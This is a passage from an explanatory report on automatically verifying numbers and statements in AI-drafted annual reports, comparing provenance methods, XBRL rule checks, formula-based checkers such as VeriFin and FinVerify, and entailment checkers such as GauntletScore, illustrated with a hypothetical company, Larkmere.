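The protection also works only if the model uses the tags. Solatorio reports that early experiments produced tags with "reasonable recall" but gives no figures. SymGen has the same weakness, since a model can type a number where it should have written a pointer. In both systems, software can list the digits that have no link, but it has no equally simple way to list unsupported words.

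### Links found afterwards

The alternative is to let the model write freely and then search the records for evidence. Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), of the AI company Domyn, describe such a system in *ProvenanceTrace*. One model splits the text into atomic claims, and a second pass compares each claim with the sentence it came from. The system searches the stored documents for the names and keywords in each claim, then ranks the passages it finds by how closely they match the claim in wording and meaning. It also checks the value, unit and scale of numerical claims. If a claim seems unsupported, a language model makes the final decision on whether the evidence backs it.

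In one of two trials, eight AI agents worked together to answer questions about investments. The other trial used general-knowledge questions, with Wikipedia as the reference.

| | Investment questions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 840 | 723 |
| Claims | 23,093 | 3,082 |
| Searches with a supporting source in the top five results | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Claims labelled as supported | 87.4% | 69.6% |
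| Claims labelled as hallucinations | 12.6% | 30.4% |

These figures show that the system runs, but not that its labels are right. Domyn's own model produced the labels, which record whether the evidence supported each claim, and no person checked a sample of them. Saxena and colleagues call the results a proof of concept and did not compare the system with any other method.

It is also doubtful that 30.4% of the general-knowledge claims were hallucinations. The questions included "In what year did World War II begin?", which a current model is very unlikely to get wrong. The search probably often missed the right passage, and the researchers attributed the lower rate of support to the size and noise of Wikipedia. At a company, each such miss would lead someone to look for a problem that does not exist.

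The higher rate of support for investment answers may be inflated. The stored evidence included the agents' own logs and intermediate output as well as the data they had fetched. If one agent misread a figure and another repeated it in the final answer, the first agent's notes could count as support for the second agent's claim. A company can avoid this by allowing only original records as evidence.

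Searching afterwards covers the parts of Larkmere's sentence that have no numbers, but it might not reject them. If last year's annual report is among the stored documents, the search could find "driven mainly by subscriptions" there, word for word, and a ranking that rewards similar wording would put that passage near the top. For the claim about customers, the best match would probably be the customer ledger, which supports the claim. The search could reveal the error only if it also brought up the ownership file.

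The two approaches suit different parts of a draft:

| | Link made during drafting | Link found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Material it needs | Data with a named field for each value | Any searchable text |
| Parts of the draft it covers | Values that the model points to or tags | Any claim, including words |
| After someone edits the draft | Typing over a number removes the link | The search can run again on the new text |
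| Typical failure | Wrong field, or no link | Evidence missed, or a similar passage from the wrong period |

For an annual report, it makes sense to use pointers for figures from the ledger and to search for evidence for every other claim. The search should run on the final version, because people will have edited the draft by then.

### The source cited and the source used

A record can support a claim even if the model got the claim from somewhere else. Suppose Larkmere's model had taken "driven mainly by services" from a manager's email, and a later search had attached the ledger as the source. The citation would be valid because the ledger supports the claim, but the model would have written the claim without using the ledger. If the email had been wrong, the draft would have been wrong too.

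Models can also depart from a document they have been given. Solatorio cites an experiment in which researchers altered a drug dosage in the material they gave a model. The model sometimes "corrected" it to a different value, presumably because the altered dose conflicted with what it had learned in training. If the researchers had left the true dose in place, the model could have given the same answer from memory or from the document, and a citation to the document would have supported it either way.

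A company can test whether a drafted figure comes from the records by changing that figure in a copy of them and asking the model for the paragraph again. If the copy now shows revenue of $431.2m and the draft still has $412.6m, the number came from somewhere else, perhaps an earlier draft or a press release. In a similar test, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for obituaries of 167 famous scientists and of invented variants with altered facts. A model then answered questions from the obituaries, and 72% of its answers matched the data when GPT-3.5 had used pointers, compared with 69% when it had not. With two examples in the prompt, this small advantage disappeared. The scores don't show how often GPT-3.5 relied on memory instead of the data, because an obituary that left out a fact also lost marks.

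This evidence comes from medicine and biography, and much of it is from old models, so it cannot show how often a current model drafting an annual report cites one record and uses another. Saxena and colleagues measured whether evidence supported a claim, not whether the model had used it. Logs of the files a model opened narrow down which records it may have used, and they may matter if an investor later sues, but a model can open a file without using it.

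A number's source is certain only when software inserts the number. With SymGen, software copies the value from the field named in the pointer, so the value can't come from the model's memory. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, software calculated the results from the lines an agent had quoted. Proof-Carrying Numbers offers less certainty, because a model could type a figure from memory and add a tag that happens to match. In all of these systems, the model still chooses the words around the number.

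A filing is accurate if the records support its claims. If the ledger shows revenue of $412.6m, a claim of that figure is faithful wherever the model found it. Where the model found the figure matters when someone has to work out how an error got in, or wants to reuse the same process next year. A provenance record should therefore label a value "inserted from the ledger" only when software inserted it, and "supported by the ledger" when a search found the match later.

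## How can the numbers in a draft be checked automatically?

An annual report can contain thousands of numbers, and most of them change every year. Software can check many of them without a language model, because the numbers in a set of accounts depend on one another. If someone mistypes a number, a sum or comparison elsewhere in the accounts often comes out wrong.

### Rules that accounts have to obey

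A company's accounts have three main parts. The income statement shows revenue, costs and profit for the year. The balance sheet shows what the company owns and owes on the last day, and the cash flow statement shows the money that came in and went out. Panda (2026), in *FINVERBENCH*, a test of whether AI can find errors in accounts, uses rules that link the three:

| Rule | What must match |
|---|---|
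| Balance | Total assets = total liabilities + shareholders' equity |
| Sums | The lines in a section add up to its subtotal, and the subtotals add up to the total |
| Profit | Net income on the income statement = net income at the start of the cash flow statement |
| Cash | Cash at the end of the cash flow statement = cash on the balance sheet |
| Retained earnings | Change over the year = net income − dividends − share buybacks |
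| Prior period | Last year's closing balance = this year's opening balance, unless the company has restated it |

If a rule fails, at least one of its numbers is wrong, though the rule can't show which. A pass is weaker evidence, because an error can change several numbers consistently. For example, booking a sale in the wrong year raises revenue, profit, the amount customers owe and equity together, so every rule still passes.

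XBRL files also contain rules of this kind. Along with its tagged figures, a company files calculation relationships, which list the lines that add up to each total. A typical one is gross profit = revenue − cost of sales, and XBRL International explains that validation software flags a report whose figures break it. These relationships link different concepts within one period, so software can't use them to check a growth rate, which compares two periods. It also can't use them to check whether Larkmere's subscriptions and services add up to its total revenue, because all three figures have the same concept, revenue, and differ only in the label for the product.

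XBRL US, the American branch of the same organisation, has a Data Quality Committee (DQC) that publishes free rules to fill some of these gaps. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic*, describes three of them, and XBRL US's *Calculated Ratio Consistency Checks* (2026) sets out a fourth, in force since June 2026:

| DQC rule | What it flags | Example |
|---|---|---|
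| 0015 | A negative value for something that cannot be negative | A cost of −$5m |
| 0117 | Parts that do not add up to their total, such as products or regions | Subscriptions of $214.0m and services of $198.6m, with total revenue of $421.6m |
| 0126 | Lines that do not add up under the calculation relationships | Current assets of 60 and other assets of 45, with total assets of 100 |
| 0227 | A ratio that does not match its numerator and denominator | Earnings of $123,000 on 100,000 shares, reported as $1.25 a share instead of $1.23 |

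Companies can run these rules before they file, which saves them and the regulator time on corrections, according to the SEC's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data* (2026). XBRL US's *Success Builds Momentum to Enact Additional Rules and Improve Element Selection Process* (2016) reports that when the first rules came out, the errors they covered fell 64% between the first quarters of 2015 and 2016. That figure excludes errors that no rule covered. The committee is still adding rules, and XBRL US's *Approximate Public Exposure Periods for DQC Rules and Guidance* lists eight more checks as open for comment until 15 January 2027.

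### Allowing for rounding

A program that required exact sums would flag many correct accounts because of rounding. Suppose Larkmere's subscriptions were $214.04m and its services $198.64m. The accounts would show these as $214.0m and $198.6m, which add up to $412.6m, but would show the true total of $412.68m as $412.7m.

The usual solution is to treat each rounded number as a range, extending half a unit in the last reported place on either side. A reported 12 could stand for anything from 11.5 to 12.5, in the example from XBRL International's *Requirements for Calculations 1.1*. A sum is consistent if the range for the reported total overlaps the range for the calculated one:

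| Figure | Reported | Could be anything from |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | $214.0m | $213.95m to $214.05m |
| Services | $198.6m | $198.55m to $198.65m |
| Calculated total | | $412.50m to $412.70m |
| Reported total | $412.7m | $412.65m to $412.75m |

The ranges for the two totals overlap, so the program passes them. It would flag a reported total of $412.9m, because the unrounded figure would be at least $412.85m, which is above the calculated range. But the allowance for rounding grows with the number of lines added. With twenty lines instead of two, the calculated total could be off by up to $1.0m in either direction, and the program could miss an error smaller than that.

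Growth rates need the same allowance, unless the program calculates them from the ledger's full figures.

### How much fixed rules find

Panda took the accounts of 43 large US companies and planted a single error in each of 1,942 copies. A program with 15 fixed rules found 52.8% of the errors and raised no false alarms. It caught every error that broke a link between two statements but only 14% of the errors in comparisons between years. With no allowance for small differences, the size of an error hardly affected whether the program found it. It found an error if one of its rules used the altered number and missed it otherwise.

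With 30 rules, the program found every error but also flagged every clean set of accounts. The test accounts leave out many lines, and some of the extra rules work only when no lines are missing. One rule, for example, equated a company's investing cash flow with its spending on buildings and equipment, leaving out acquisitions. A company checking its own accounts has all the lines, so it should be able to use more rules with fewer false alarms.

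Adding language models to fixed rules seems to help only a little when the rules already cover the problem. *AUDITFLOW* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 cases from real filings, each breaking one of three DQC rules (0015, 0117 or 0126). A system had to give both the number in the filing and the number that the rule implied. Fixed checks alone got 86.7% right. A team of three agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the same checks as tools, got 87.7%. Without the checks, on a sample of 300 cases, accuracy fell by 27 percentage points with Claude and by 60 with GPT-6.1-sol.

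Beskorovainyi entered a program with no language model in a 2026 contest based on the same three rules. It answered 680 cases in 1.4 seconds and got 95.3% right, compared with 97.8% for the two joint winners. Beskorovainyi shows that the official results are misleading in attributing most of the winners' mistakes to "calculation". In at least 23 of the 25 errors with this label, the right answer was just the reported number with its sign reversed, so the winners had picked the wrong fact or applied the wrong rule. Similarly, Guan and colleagues found that arithmetic caused only two of 190 errors in agents' answers.

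Both tests consist of filings with known violations, so neither shows how often the systems would raise a false alarm on correct accounts.

### Asking a language model to find the errors

Fixed rules work on tables of accounts, but many of the numbers in an annual report are in sentences. A company could instead give a model the draft and the evidence and ask it to find errors. The results for numbers vary widely.

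Panda gave 14 models the same 105 sets of accounts, 43 clean and 62 with a planted error. Nine of the models flagged 95% to 100% of the clean accounts. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged all 43, so their warnings did not help separate clean accounts from faulty ones. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, found all 62 errors and raised no false alarms.

Most of the false alarms were not arithmetic mistakes. GPT-4.1 flagged Cisco's accounts because cash, money owed by customers and inventory came to $18.2bn, while total current assets were $35.0bn. Both numbers were right, and the difference came from lines the test left out. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it gave every model a checklist of simplified sums. A different prompt might produce far fewer false alarms, but Panda did not test other prompts across the models.

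Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score also needs a correction. Some planted errors had stray decimals, such as $534.66m in accounts that otherwise used whole millions, and the model sometimes flagged the decimals as suspicious. When Panda rounded the errors to match the surrounding figures, the model found 79% of them, still with no false alarms. That figure is the better guide to a real draft, where a wrong number would normally look like the others.

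Models that judge one answer at a time can be too lenient or too strict. In *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026), a model judged 600 answers that Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, gave to questions about company accounts. The judge accepted 87 of the 232 wrong answers (38%) and 166 of the 368 right ones (45%), which is barely better than accepting answers at random. In a test by Guan and colleagues on the same questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged its own answers and accepted only four of 96 wrong ones, but it rejected 247 of 501 right ones. It had only excerpts from the company filings, which may explain some of its strictness.

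### VeriFin: taking the formula from somewhere else

VeriFin uses a language model to interpret the question and fixed procedures to decide whether the answer is right. One of its test questions asks for Apple's total operating expenses in the 2025 financial year, with the total blanked out of the income statement. The system works in five steps:

1. It retrieves the relevant parts of the filing, and a model writes an answer. VeriFin treats this answer as an untested claim.
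2. A model plans the check by listing the measure, period, unit and inputs. Here the inputs are research and development costs and selling, general and administrative costs, in millions of dollars.
3. A program looks for a filed XBRL fact for each input, with the right concept, period and unit. It finds $34,550m and $27,601m, and it uses these values even if the model copied different ones.
4. The system looks for a formula in a source that does not depend on the answer. It can use a calculation stated in the question, the filing's calculation relationships, a list of standard definitions or a definition in the filing's text. Apple's calculation relationships show that the two costs add up to the total.
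5. Z3, a program that works out whether a set of mathematical statements can all be true together, compares the result with the answer.

If *v* is the model's answer in millions of dollars, Z3 receives these statements:

> *x*₁ = 34,550
> *x*₂ = 27,601
> *t* = *x*₁ + *x*₂
> |*t* − *v*| ≤ 0.5

The total *t* is 62,151. Apple reports in whole millions, so the 0.5 is half a unit in the last reported place. VeriFin accepts 62,151 as the model's answer because all four statements can then be true. If the model answered 61,251, they can't all be true, so VeriFin rejects the answer and lists the statements that conflict. VeriFin abstains if it can't find an input or a formula, or if it finds more than one possible formula.

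A calculator could check a sum like this as well as Z3 does, and Guan and colleagues simply recalculated the answers when they used the same questions. Most of the protection comes from the third and fourth steps, which stop the model from choosing its own inputs and formula.

Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on 600 such questions, a set called XBRLFiling. It accepted none of 92 wrong claims, while four other methods accepted between 6 and all 92 of them. The figure of 92 matches the results for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of six models whose answers VeriFin checked:

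| Answers from | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0 | 231 | 304 | 63 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 92 | 455 | 46 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 3 | 560 | 37 | 0 |

Across all six models, VeriFin rejected 1,375 wrong answers and accepted none. However, the test suited the system, because Hall and colleagues built the questions from the calculation relationships in companies' filings, which is one of the places VeriFin looks for formulas. For most questions, it could therefore look up the method that produced the reference answer.

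The last row of the table shows a problem that will grow as models improve. GPT-5.5 gave only three wrong answers, so 37 of VeriFin's 40 rejections were false alarms. In some of these, VeriFin chose the wrong period, for instance by comparing a correct answer for 2025 with facts for 2026. In another, it confused the value of property before depreciation with the value after it. These are binding errors made by the checker instead of the writer. A reviewer who finds that nine out of ten warnings are wrong may stop reading them carefully.

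### What abstention costs

VeriFin also accepted no wrong answers on two question sets that Hall and colleagues had not built, both about companies' financial reports, but it abstained much more often there. Depending on the model, it gave no decision on 18% to 51% of 67 FinanceBench questions and on 20% to 38% of 403 TAT-DQA questions. In several cases the right number was in the evidence, but VeriFin could not connect it to the concept in the question.

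A checker that abstained on everything would never accept a wrong claim, so a count of false accepts means little without the number of abstentions. A person also has to check each claim on which the checker abstains. For a legal disclosure, avoiding false accepts is often worth this extra work, provided that someone does it. For example, a program that checked Larkmere's claim about its customers by combining accounts with the same owner would have to abstain until someone supplied the ownership file.

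VeriFin's rejections can also help a model correct its answers. When simply asked to try again, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 23% of the rejected answers. When given the list of conflicting statements, it corrected 41% on the first attempt and 56% within three. Hall and colleagues used different samples for each condition, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### FinVerify: checking more than the sum

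FinVerify, the checker that Guan and colleagues designed from their study of 190 errors, builds on VeriFin's method. A model identifies each number used in an answer and quotes the evidence for it, and a program discards any quotation that isn't in the evidence. The answer then has to pass up to five protocols:

| Protocol | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Temporal integrity | Every source was public by the date that the question sets |
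| Source fidelity | Each number is in the evidence and agrees with any filed fact |
| Comparability | The numbers share a period, unit, scale, entity and accounting basis |
| Accounting integrity | The calculation gives the stated answer and fits the company's own calculation relationships |
| Financial-model fidelity | The formula is the right one for the measure |

FinVerify accepts an answer only if the answer passes every applicable protocol, rejects it if any protocol proves a violation, and otherwise abstains.

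When asked for Texas Instruments' total current assets in 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered $8,946m, the sum of four correctly copied figures. The answer passed the tests of date, source and comparability, and repeating the sum gave the same total. But the company's calculation relationships list five items, and the model had left out the fifth, $4,804m of inventory. FinVerify rejected the answer because the total with inventory was $13,750m.

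Guan and colleagues compared FinVerify with a model judge on five sets of answers. Precision in this table is the share of accepted answers that were right:

| Answers | Checker | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Right, rejected | Abstained | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling | FinVerify | 484 | 1 | 94 | 17 | 4 | 99.8% |
| | Model judge | 254 | 4 | 92 | 247 | 3 | 98.4% |
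| FinanceBench | FinVerify | 29 | 4 | 11 | 6 | 17 | 87.9% |
| | Model judge | 23 | 10 | 12 | 22 | 0 | 69.7% |
| Agents' multi-step analyses | FinVerify | 69 | 21 | 135 | 65 | 67 | 76.7% |
| | Model judge | 155 | 120 | 69 | 12 | 1 | 56.4% |
| FinQA | FinVerify | 397 | 49 | 25 | 46 | 83 | 89.0% |
| | Model judge | 150 | 26 | 67 | 333 | 24 | 85.2% |
| TAT-QA | FinVerify | 501 | 43 | 4 | 13 | 39 | 92.1% |
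| | Model judge | 203 | 15 | 39 | 338 | 5 | 93.1% |

The agents' analyses most resemble a drafted MD&A because each answer interprets several figures. On these analyses, FinVerify was much better than the judge at stopping wrong answers, but almost a quarter of the answers it accepted were still wrong, and it accepted only 69 of the 167 right answers. These results may overstate its performance, since Guan and colleagues designed the protocols around the errors in the same set.

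FinVerify's precision on the FinanceBench questions was 87.9%, compared with 100% for VeriFin, although Guan and colleagues reused answers from VeriFin's own test. The difference comes from four answers that FinVerify accepted but that were marked wrong. FinanceBench's reference answers are sentences, which makes some answers hard to mark. One of the four was 20.0 where the reference was "approximately $20 billion", and another was −3.0 where the reference described a fall from 24.6% to 21.6%. If all four were right, FinVerify's precision would also be 100%.

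The two systems also have different rules for accepting an answer. VeriFin abstains when it has no authoritative formula. FinVerify skips any protocol that does not apply and can accept an answer based on the others, so it may accept a consistent answer about the wrong item. Of the definitions in VeriFin's list, 19 are specific to FinanceBench. Guan and colleagues did not run VeriFin themselves, so the two percentages don't show which system is safer.

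### Different checks for different claims, and near misses

VeriFin and FinVerify check answers to questions. A draft has no questions, so a program must first work out what kind of claim each sentence makes. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *FinGround*, split text into atomic claims and send each one to a check that suits its type:

| Type of claim | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Total revenue was $42.3bn | Compare with the cell in the table |
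| Temporal | Revenue declined in the third quarter | Find the period and compare it |
| Entity attribute | Jane Smith is the finance chief | Match the name with the role |
| Comparative | Revenue grew 15% in a year | Recalculate |
| Regulatory | A rule requires this disclosure | Look up the rule |
| Computational | Gross margin was 62.4% | Find the formula among 47 templates and recalculate |

This routing matters because a general-purpose checker may find the right passage but not do the calculation. When Guo and colleagues removed the six types, the share of unsupported claims in the system's final answers roughly doubled.

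FinGround is weakest on numbers that are nearly right. It found 90.2% of all unsupported claims, but only 71.4% of those with a value within 5% of the truth. Swapping two digits in Larkmere's revenue to give $416.2m would create an error of only 0.9%. FinGround could miss this because it relies on a language model for most of its verdicts, and a model can treat two similar numbers as matching. A program that subtracted the draft figure from the correct ledger figure would always detect the error.

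These results come from models of around 2024, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and newer models may catch more near misses. A better model would not fix a separate weakness, the tolerance for recalculated figures. FinGround allows a difference of 0.5%, which for Apple's operating expenses would be about $311m. FinVerify's formula check allows 0.01%, or about $6m, and VeriFin allows $0.5m. A company should base the tolerance on how it rounds its figures, because a flat percentage allows larger errors in larger numbers.

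About half of FinGround's false alarms involved hedged wording such as "approximately", and another 31% involved restated figures, where an old and a new version of the same number both exist. Both are common in annual reports, so checks on disclosures could produce similar false alarms.

### Before anything has been filed

All these studies used documents that companies had already published. When VeriFin checks Apple's expenses, it can look up facts that Apple has tagged with a concept, period and unit, and Apple's list of which items add up to which totals. Someone drafting Larkmere's annual report has the same kind of data for last year's revenue of $371.9m, but this year's $412.6m is only in the ledger and the consolidation file (the workbook or system that combines the accounts of a group's companies and removes sales between them). These records use the company's own account codes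 and usually have no XBRL tags.

The FinQA and TAT-QA results suggest how much filed facts and calculation relationships matter, because in those tests FinVerify had only a passage and a table to work from. Of the 59 wrong answers in TAT-QA, it rejected four and accepted 43. Its precision was 92.1%, compared with 90.9% for accepting every answer unchecked. A ledger is more orderly than a passage and a table, so a company could do better, but only if it first builds a substitute for the missing tags.

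The substitute would be a table that maps each account code to a concept, entity, period and unit, and a list of approved formulas. The program could then look up Larkmere's revenue in the ledger much as VeriFin looks up Apple's expenses in a filing. Someone who wasn't involved in the drafting would have to check the table, because one wrong entry could affect every claim that uses that account. If the code for a services contract were mapped to subscriptions, the program would confirm a wrong subscriptions figure wherever it appeared.

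A company can also tag its draft financial statements early and run the DQC rules on them. The rules would catch sums that don't add up and values with the wrong sign. The tagged statements would also give a program something to compare with the numbers in the MD&A, which isn't tagged. A match would show only that the two parts of the draft agree, so the company would still have to trace the statements back to the consolidation file and the ledger.

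Structured data may also reduce errors in the draft. Lugo's *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds* describes a study of 5,000 annual reports in which AI had an error rate of 9.19% when it worked from XBRL, much lower than with plain text or web pages.

The tags can be wrong, and a checker that trusts them will repeat their errors. In July 2025, SEC staff warned companies about scaling errors in the tagged value of their publicly held shares. One company had reported $78 million in the readable version of its annual report but $78 in the tagged data, according to the notice quoted in *SEC Staff* (2025), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net. A checker that compared a correct draft with that tag would reject the draft. In the UK, the FRC's *Structured Digital Reporting* finds that earnings per share is still one of the most common sources of error, usually because of scale,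 and that some companies tag the same figure differently within one report. Cooley's *The Ten Most Common XBRL Errors for Form 10-Ks* includes wrong tags, unnecessary custom tags and wrong signs.

These sources describe types of error but give no overall rate, so it is hard to estimate how often the errors would mislead a checker. A wrong tag can make a checker pass a wrong number or reject a right one, even if the tag makes little difference to the share price. The errors may not harm investors much. Foshag (2025) compared annual reports that broke DQC rules with those that did not and found no evidence that share prices reflected information less efficiently after a report with an error.

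With a sound mapping table, a program could confirm Larkmere's $412.6m and 10.9% from the ledger. It could also reject "driven mainly by subscriptions", since subscriptions supplied 31% of the increase, but someone would first have to write a formula that defines "mainly" as more than half.

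## How can statements that are not numbers be checked?

Most sentences in an annual report are harder to turn into a formula than "driven mainly by subscriptions". Companies cannot check "demand remained strong" with arithmetic on a ledger, for example, so they need another way to compare words with records. The most general method is entailment checking, in which a model decides whether a passage supports a claim. A passage supports a claim if a careful reader would accept the claim based on the passage alone.

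In the classic form of the task, a record can support a claim, contradict it or leave it open. Larkmere's customer ledger, for example, supports "one buyer paid $27.1m", contradicts "no buyer paid more than $20m" and leaves open "the largest buyer is a bank". Many checkers merge the last two answers into "not supported". A company should keep them separate, because it has to correct a contradicted claim but may only need more evidence for an open one.

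### Entailment checkers and their error rates

The checkers of the early 2020s, such as FactCC (2020) and AlignScore (2023), mostly compared summaries with their source articles. In 2024, MiniCheck showed that a small model trained on artificial examples could match GPT-4 at this task. In 2026, several companies released decision models, which answer a closed question with a probability instead of text. According to Hobbs and Hinson, these models hold the top five places on the public leaderboard for LLM-AggreFact, the main test of entailment checkers.

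LLM-AggreFact contains 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, each with a source text and a human verdict on whether the text supports the claim. The sources include news articles, meetings and Wikipedia, but none of the datasets consists of company filings or contracts. A checker's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims it accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. A checker that accepted everything would score 50%. In November 2026, the best system on the leaderboard, nimble-v4-max, scored 79.45%.

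Hobbs and Hinson report a score of 79.51% for their system, GauntletScore, which is a tie given the margin of error of about one point. They founded the company that sells the system. They have published its verdicts, so others can check the score, but they keep its code and which models it uses secret.

GauntletScore splits a claim into parts and asks models from different providers, called readers, a closed question about each part. It stores every answer with its source. A fixed rule starts from even odds that the claim is supported, and each answer can shift the odds only by a limited amount. Two fast readers check every claim, and a slower third reader also checks it unless both are confident that the source supports it. A contradiction counts only when two readers agree.

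| Checker | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| Fast reader A alone | 89.1% | 66.6% |
| Fast reader B alone | 88.4% | 66.3% |
| GauntletScore | 81.9% | 77.2% |

Each fast reader accepts about 89% of supported claims and catches about two thirds of unsupported ones. If these rates held for a filing with 1,000 claims, ten of them unsupported, a fast reader would catch about seven of the ten and wrongly flag about 110 supported claims. GauntletScore would catch about eight and wrongly flag about 180. With either tool, staff would review at least 16 false alarms for every unsupported claim it catches.

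Hobbs and Hinson require two readers to agree on a contradiction because false alarms teach people to ignore a checker. But this rule can also let more unsupported claims through. On a sample of 2,992 claims, GauntletScore caught 77.5% of the unsupported ones, while the third reader alone caught 79.5%. Wrongly accepting a claim in a legal disclosure can be expensive, so a company might prefer to have a person review any claim that even one reader objects to.

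The part of the benchmark most like a drafted MD&A is a set of news summaries, each several sentences long and mostly right, sometimes with one wrong detail. Fast reader A caught only 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while GauntletScore caught 33. Much of that gain came from reading one sentence at a time, which is a good reason to split a draft into atomic claims before checking it.

If a draft already cites a source for each claim, the checker must decide whether that source supports the claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 624 pairs of claims and sources from one long report. The researchers, who work at PwC, had put errors into about 60% of the report's claims. They scored the models by F1, which is high only if most of the citations a model passes are good and it passes most of the good ones. Scores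 for factual support ranged from 0.65 to 0.75. These differences were too small to separate the models statistically, although the most expensive model cost 49 times as much as the cheapest.

The models caught at least 86% of even the subtlest planted errors. Their main fault was that they rejected between 18% and 47% of the good citations. In a disclosure, rejecting a good citation is safer than accepting a bad one, but it creates work.

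### Whether the checker uses the evidence

A checker can also reach the right verdict from memory. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, asked models to judge claims and cite the sentences they relied on, then deleted those sentences and asked again. A model that relied on them should answer that it lacks the information, but on a set of claims about Wikipedia articles, four models kept 25% to 56% of their original accuracy.

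Some of those repeated verdicts may be legitimate, because another sentence in the article can support the same claim. The models were also small or old, and Wikipedia contains many facts that a model has already learned. But the training method clearly matters. One of the models kept 89% of its accuracy without the evidence after ordinary training on claims with their evidence, but only 1% after training that included examples with the evidence removed.

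A model's training data cannot include Larkmere's results for a year the company has not yet reported, but it may well include last year's report, in which subscriptions drove the growth. Larkmere can run the same test on its own checker by deleting the relevant ledger pages and checking the draft again. If the checker still accepts "driven mainly by subscriptions", its result did not depend on those pages.

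### Causes

Causes seem to be especially hard for models to check. In *LongNovel* (2026), a test on summaries of novels, models were best at finding invented events and wrong numbers, and worst at finding changed causes and changed sequences of events. GauntletScore has a separate check for causal claims, but Hobbs and Hinson switched it off for the benchmark, so their score does not measure how well it works.

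When "driven by" refers to parts of a total, a company can avoid the problem by turning the claim into a comparison of contributions:

> contribution of a part = change in that part ÷ change in the total

At Larkmere, subscriptions contributed 31% and services the rest, so the claim is false whether "mainly" means more than half or the largest share. If three business lines had contributed 40%, 35% and 25%, the two meanings would give different answers for the largest line, so the company should choose one meaning before anyone writes the draft.

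A checker also has to choose how finely to divide the total. "Driven mainly by services" is right when the total is divided by business line, but dividing it by contract shows that the contract that has ended added $15.0m, more than all subscriptions together. A checker that has figures only for the two business lines would pass the corrected sentence and never show the reviewer that contract.

A contribution shows where growth appeared in the accounts but does not establish why it happened. If the draft said growth was "driven by our new pricing", Larkmere could separate the effect of higher prices from the effect of more sales, but its ledger would not show how many customers would have bought at the old prices. A reviewer should ask for an analysis that supports the causal claim or change the wording to match the accounts.

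### Denials

An ordinary entailment checker is poorly suited to "no customer accounted for 10% or more of revenue". It sees a few passages, and finding no large customer in them proves little. A denial needs a complete search of a defined set, which for Larkmere takes three steps:

1. Define the set. It contains everyone who bought from Larkmere during the year, with buyers under common control counted as one customer.
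2. Show that the set is complete. The amounts on the list must add up to total revenue, $412.6m.
3. Test every member. The threshold is 10% of $412.6m, or $41.26m.

If a program skipped the grouping in the first step, the claim would pass, because the two buyers with the same owner exceed the threshold only when combined. The ownership file has to cover small buyers too, since several under one owner could together exceed the threshold.

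The second step matters just as much. If the list added up to only $398.0m, the missing $14.6m could all be sales to the buyer that paid $27.1m. That buyer's total would then be $41.7m, just over the threshold, so even without the ownership problem, the checker would have to abstain until someone found the missing sales.

Many denials, such as "we are not a party to any material litigation", cannot be checked against a total. The company can combine the case lists from its legal department, outside lawyers and subsidiaries, but it has no figure comparable to total revenue that would reveal a missing case. The check therefore depends partly on the people who confirm that their lists are complete.

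### Characterisations

A statement like "Demand was strong" cannot be checked until someone specifies what would make it false. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem when they built a test of models as checkers. They discarded about 6% of their criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, including one that asked for the "most up-to-date" information without specifying a date.

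A company can agree on a measure in advance, such as calling growth "strong" only if revenue rises by at least 10%. That rule alone doesn't settle whether Larkmere's growth was strong, because revenue grew 10.9% with the one-off contract and 6.9% without it. The provenance record should therefore store the measure, the threshold and any exclusions, so that nobody can choose them afterwards to justify the wording.

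Without an agreed measure, the verdict depends on the model. Peng and colleagues found that models sometimes accepted partial evidence as enough and sometimes added requirements that the criterion did not contain. GPT-5.4 was strict when it checked records of coding work and more lenient with research reports. GauntletScore takes a different approach in normal use and lists opinions and forecasts without scoring them. A company that uses such a tool has to make sure that someone reads the list, because an unscored sentence can still mislead investors. (The law has separate rules for opinions.)

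### Contracts

Suppose Larkmere's draft also states that Larkmere serves a large client "under a three-year agreement". The original contract set a three-year term, but a later amendment cut it to one year. An entailment checker given only the original contract would correctly mark the claim as supported, even though the amendment made it false.

To check the description, someone has to find the operative clause (the one that creates the right or duty in question), the definitions it relies on, and every later amendment, waiver or side letter that changes it. Once they have put these together as they stood on the filing date, they can give the entailment checker a short text and a specific claim, which is the kind of problem it handles best.

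Finding all the documents is harder, because "there are no other amendments" is itself a denial. Larkmere would need a contract register it trusts, or confirmation from the people who manage the contract. A notice of termination may also be in someone's email. If two lawyers could reasonably read the clause differently, the checker should abstain and leave the decision to a lawyer.

### Contradictions between a company's own documents

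A company describes the same year in an earnings release, a set of slides, a call with analysts and the annual report. If Larkmere's release said that services had led its growth and its annual report said subscriptions had, at least one document would be wrong. A reader could notice the contradiction without access to the ledger.

Comparing every claim in one document with every claim in another is wasteful. A 10-K with 1,000 claims and a release with 200 would produce 200,000 pairs, most of them about unrelated things. A program can group claims that share a binding and compare only those within a group. A model can judge the pairs that contain no numbers.

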